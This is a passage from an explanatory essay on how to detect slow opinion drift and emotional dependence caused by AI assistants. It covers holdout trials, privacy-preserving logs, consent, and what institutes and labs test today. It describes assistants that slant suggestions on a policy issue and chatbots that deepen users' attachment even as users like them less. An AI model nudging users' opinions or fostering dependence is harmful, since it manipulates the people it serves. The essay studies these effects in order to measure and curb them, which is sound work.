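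Slow drift violates the first assumption when people keep using the assistant. Suppose the older study followed people with a neutral assistant and found that a difference of 1 point in week 4 predicted a difference of 0.7 points in week 26. If the slanted assistant's true effect grows linearly to 2.5 points in week 26, it is about 0.38 points in week 4. The surrogate method would then predict only 0.38 × 0.7 ≈ 0.27 points for week 26, because it leaves out the 22 weeks of slanted suggestions after the early measurement.

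Researchers could instead compare early and late effects across several long trials of similar assistants. If the effect grows linearly, it is 6.5 times as large in week 26 as in week 4. If each week adds the same amount but a fifth of the accumulated effect fades weekly, it is 1.7 times as large. No completed long trial of a slanted writing assistant shows which multiplier is closer to the truth.

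An early measure can even suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a company that used first-session ratings as a surrogate for well-being would have favoured the relationship-seeking chatbots. Over time, people liked those chatbots less but grew more attached to them. Gausen warns that training models on short-term preferences could select features that seem beneficial at first but harm users later.

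Attachment to a chatbot is a different outcome from an opinion on traffic, but when users grow more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less, evaluators should treat continued use as a possible sign of a problem and measure well-being separately.

### What has to wait for release

After release, a company can study real work for longer and with far more people. The most useful step is to introduce the new version in stages and keep a randomly chosen holdout group of users on the old version for a time. The company would first invite users to join the study, test them without the assistant, and then randomly decide who gets the new version.

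If 5,000 people in each group complete the final test, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.0 point, less than half that of the four-week trial. If drift is linear, the e-mail assistant's effect would reach that size between weeks 10 and 11. The next version might be ready by then. The company could keep the holdout group on the original version while everyone else receives both updates, then compare the groups to measure the combined effect. Several versions might together cause detectable drift even if each causes too little to detect alone.

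Like any comparison between two models, this one misses effects that both versions share, such as making memos more alike. Measurements taken before people began using an assistant would help reveal those effects. In workplaces, the company should randomize whole offices, because colleagues read each other's memos.

Users could take a short test without the assistant in weeks 13, 26 and 52. If the company gives each person only some of these tests, chosen at random, it can check whether taking the tests changes people.

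The logs need to record employees' exposure to suggestions without revealing what each employee thinks. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for Fable models, for safety monitoring. Chats kept for only 30 days cannot support a 26-week comparison, but the company could calculate weekly counts before deleting the text: how many suggestions concerned the traffic charge, how many favoured each side and how many the user accepted. Anthropic also says it plans a system to run automated safety checks on data stored in a business customer's own infrastructure. A similar system could count suggestions there and send out only the totals.

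Adding random noise to each person's weekly count before it leaves their computer can protect individuals further. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 suggestions, nobody could infer much from one person's number, but the error added to the average for 5,000 people is only 10 / √5,000 ≈ 0.14 suggestions.

Companies can also watch for sudden changes in what people post publicly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an outage of the companion service Character.AI during which posts in a related Reddit community rose to more than 30 times their usual hourly number. During outages, many posts described anxiety, restlessness or other symptoms that the writers attributed to withdrawal. People who post during an outage are not a random sample of users, so their posts can justify starting a study but can't be used to estimate how many people are dependent.

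Before launch, the company should decide which results it will act on. For the e-mail assistant, it might promise to correct the model if the confidence interval for the effect on attitudes lies entirely above 1 point. If it tests this three times, each test should use a level of about 1.7 percent to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. The company should set a separate threshold for the audit. If 60 of every 100 suggestions favour the charge for no good reason, it can fix that without waiting half a year for proof that users' opinions have shifted.

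### Consent and deliberately slanted assistants

A long trial of a slanted assistant may change participants' political views in ways researchers can't undo. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people about the bias afterwards did not reduce the shift in their opinions. During a 26-week trial, participants may also repeat the assistant's arguments to coworkers who never agreed to take part.

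Participants who are told the direction of the slant at the start may look for it. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that some versions of the assistant may present public issues unevenly and that this could affect their opinions, without naming the issue. Researchers can explain everything at the end and correct any false or one-sided claims. They should avoid topics on which participants will soon vote.

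Researchers can often study a slant that a model already has instead of creating one. If an audit shows that a planned model favours the traffic charge, they can compare it with a corrected version. Nobody in the trial then receives a more slanted assistant than the one the company planned to release, which makes the trial easier to justify. However, the trial can't show the effect of a stronger slant.

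Employees need protection from their employer as well as from the assistant. Someone whose manager recommends the study may not feel free to refuse, and answers about city policy can reveal party loyalties. An outside team should therefore hold the answers and give the employer only group averages. Asking users about their politics and linking the answers to their logs requires clear consent, even if randomly assigning them to an old or new version may seem less intrusive because companies already change models without asking.

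Users kept on an older model can also miss improvements. For example, without its system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was more even-handed than Mythos 5. Companies should give the holdout group any urgent safety fixes, even if this makes the comparison less clean.

### What institutes and laboratories do now

The AI Security Institute has an unusually large programme of research on people. In a 2026 job advertisement, it says its Human Influence team measures how leading AI systems affect users' attitudes and behaviour, including through persuasion, advice and flattery. According to Gausen, its studies have had nearly 100,000 participants in total. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists randomized trials of emotional dependence among its methods, alongside automated tests and expert attacks on models.

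The AI Security Institute sometimes receives access to models before their public release, so it could include an unreleased model in a long trial. Its best-known long trial instead studied a model trait, using altered versions of Llama 3.1. The institute also produces tests that require fewer resources. Its RealityTest, published in June 2026, checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

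The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomized trial that follows participants over several months to examine whether prolonged use of language models changes how people see and treat one another. The trial is part of a project scheduled for January to December 2026. Its stated objectives do not include policy opinions or writing style.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards focus on the model's behaviour. The September card's contents include tests of political bias, election integrity, mental health conversations and influence campaigns, but no study that follows users for weeks. In June, Anthropic also assessed user well-being and bias by examining the model's responses to prompts.

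Most of the testing for the September card was internal. The card also describes outside work, including an assessment of AI research ability by the evaluator METR and tests of hidden malicious instructions by the security company Gray Swan. Neither concerns slow changes in users.

AI laboratories study people before releasing a model when they consider a risk severe enough. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. Of the 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Such exercises measure what people can do with a model. A study of drift would need more people and more time, and would have to retest the participants without the model.

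### Should companies have to run long studies first?

Supporters of a requirement can point out that millions of people may start using a new model within days. By the time anyone notices a problem, there may be few people left who haven't used the model or read text written with it. Removing the cause may not reverse the effect, as the experiment with X's feed suggests. Even a short trial can find something important, since changes in attachment and in beliefs about AI consciousness appeared after a month of use but not after a single session.

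A required four-week trial would usually miss the slow drift it is meant to catch, and a company could then present the null result as evidence of safety. Requiring 26 weeks would solve this but delay each version by half a year, including versions that are less slanted than the ones people already use.

Studies after release are also better value for money. At $20 an hour, a four-week trial with 2,000 people who use the assistant for 10 minutes on each of 20 working days and take two half-hour tests would cost about $173,000 in participants' pay. For $200,000, a company could give the same two tests to 10,000 existing users, who would be paid only for the tests because they already use the assistant at work. The trial could detect an effect as small as 2.2 points, but linear drift would have reached only 0.38 points after four weeks. The study of existing users could detect an effect as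 small as 1.0 point after 26 weeks, when the drift would have reached 2.5 points.

Monitoring after release is therefore the better use of money for detecting slow drift, provided that the company prepares for it before release. Once everyone has the new version, it is too late to choose a holdout group or measure people's earlier attitudes. A regulator could require both steps before launch, along with an audit of the model and published thresholds for action, without delaying the release by more than a few weeks.

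Multi-week trials before release make more sense for features that could change people quickly or create attachment, such as a new companion personality or long-term memory. For slant in general, public institutes could run 26-week trials with a fixed version of a research model. Evaluators could then combine those results with a quick audit of each new commercial model to predict its effect on users, but they would still need the holdout group to check the prediction.
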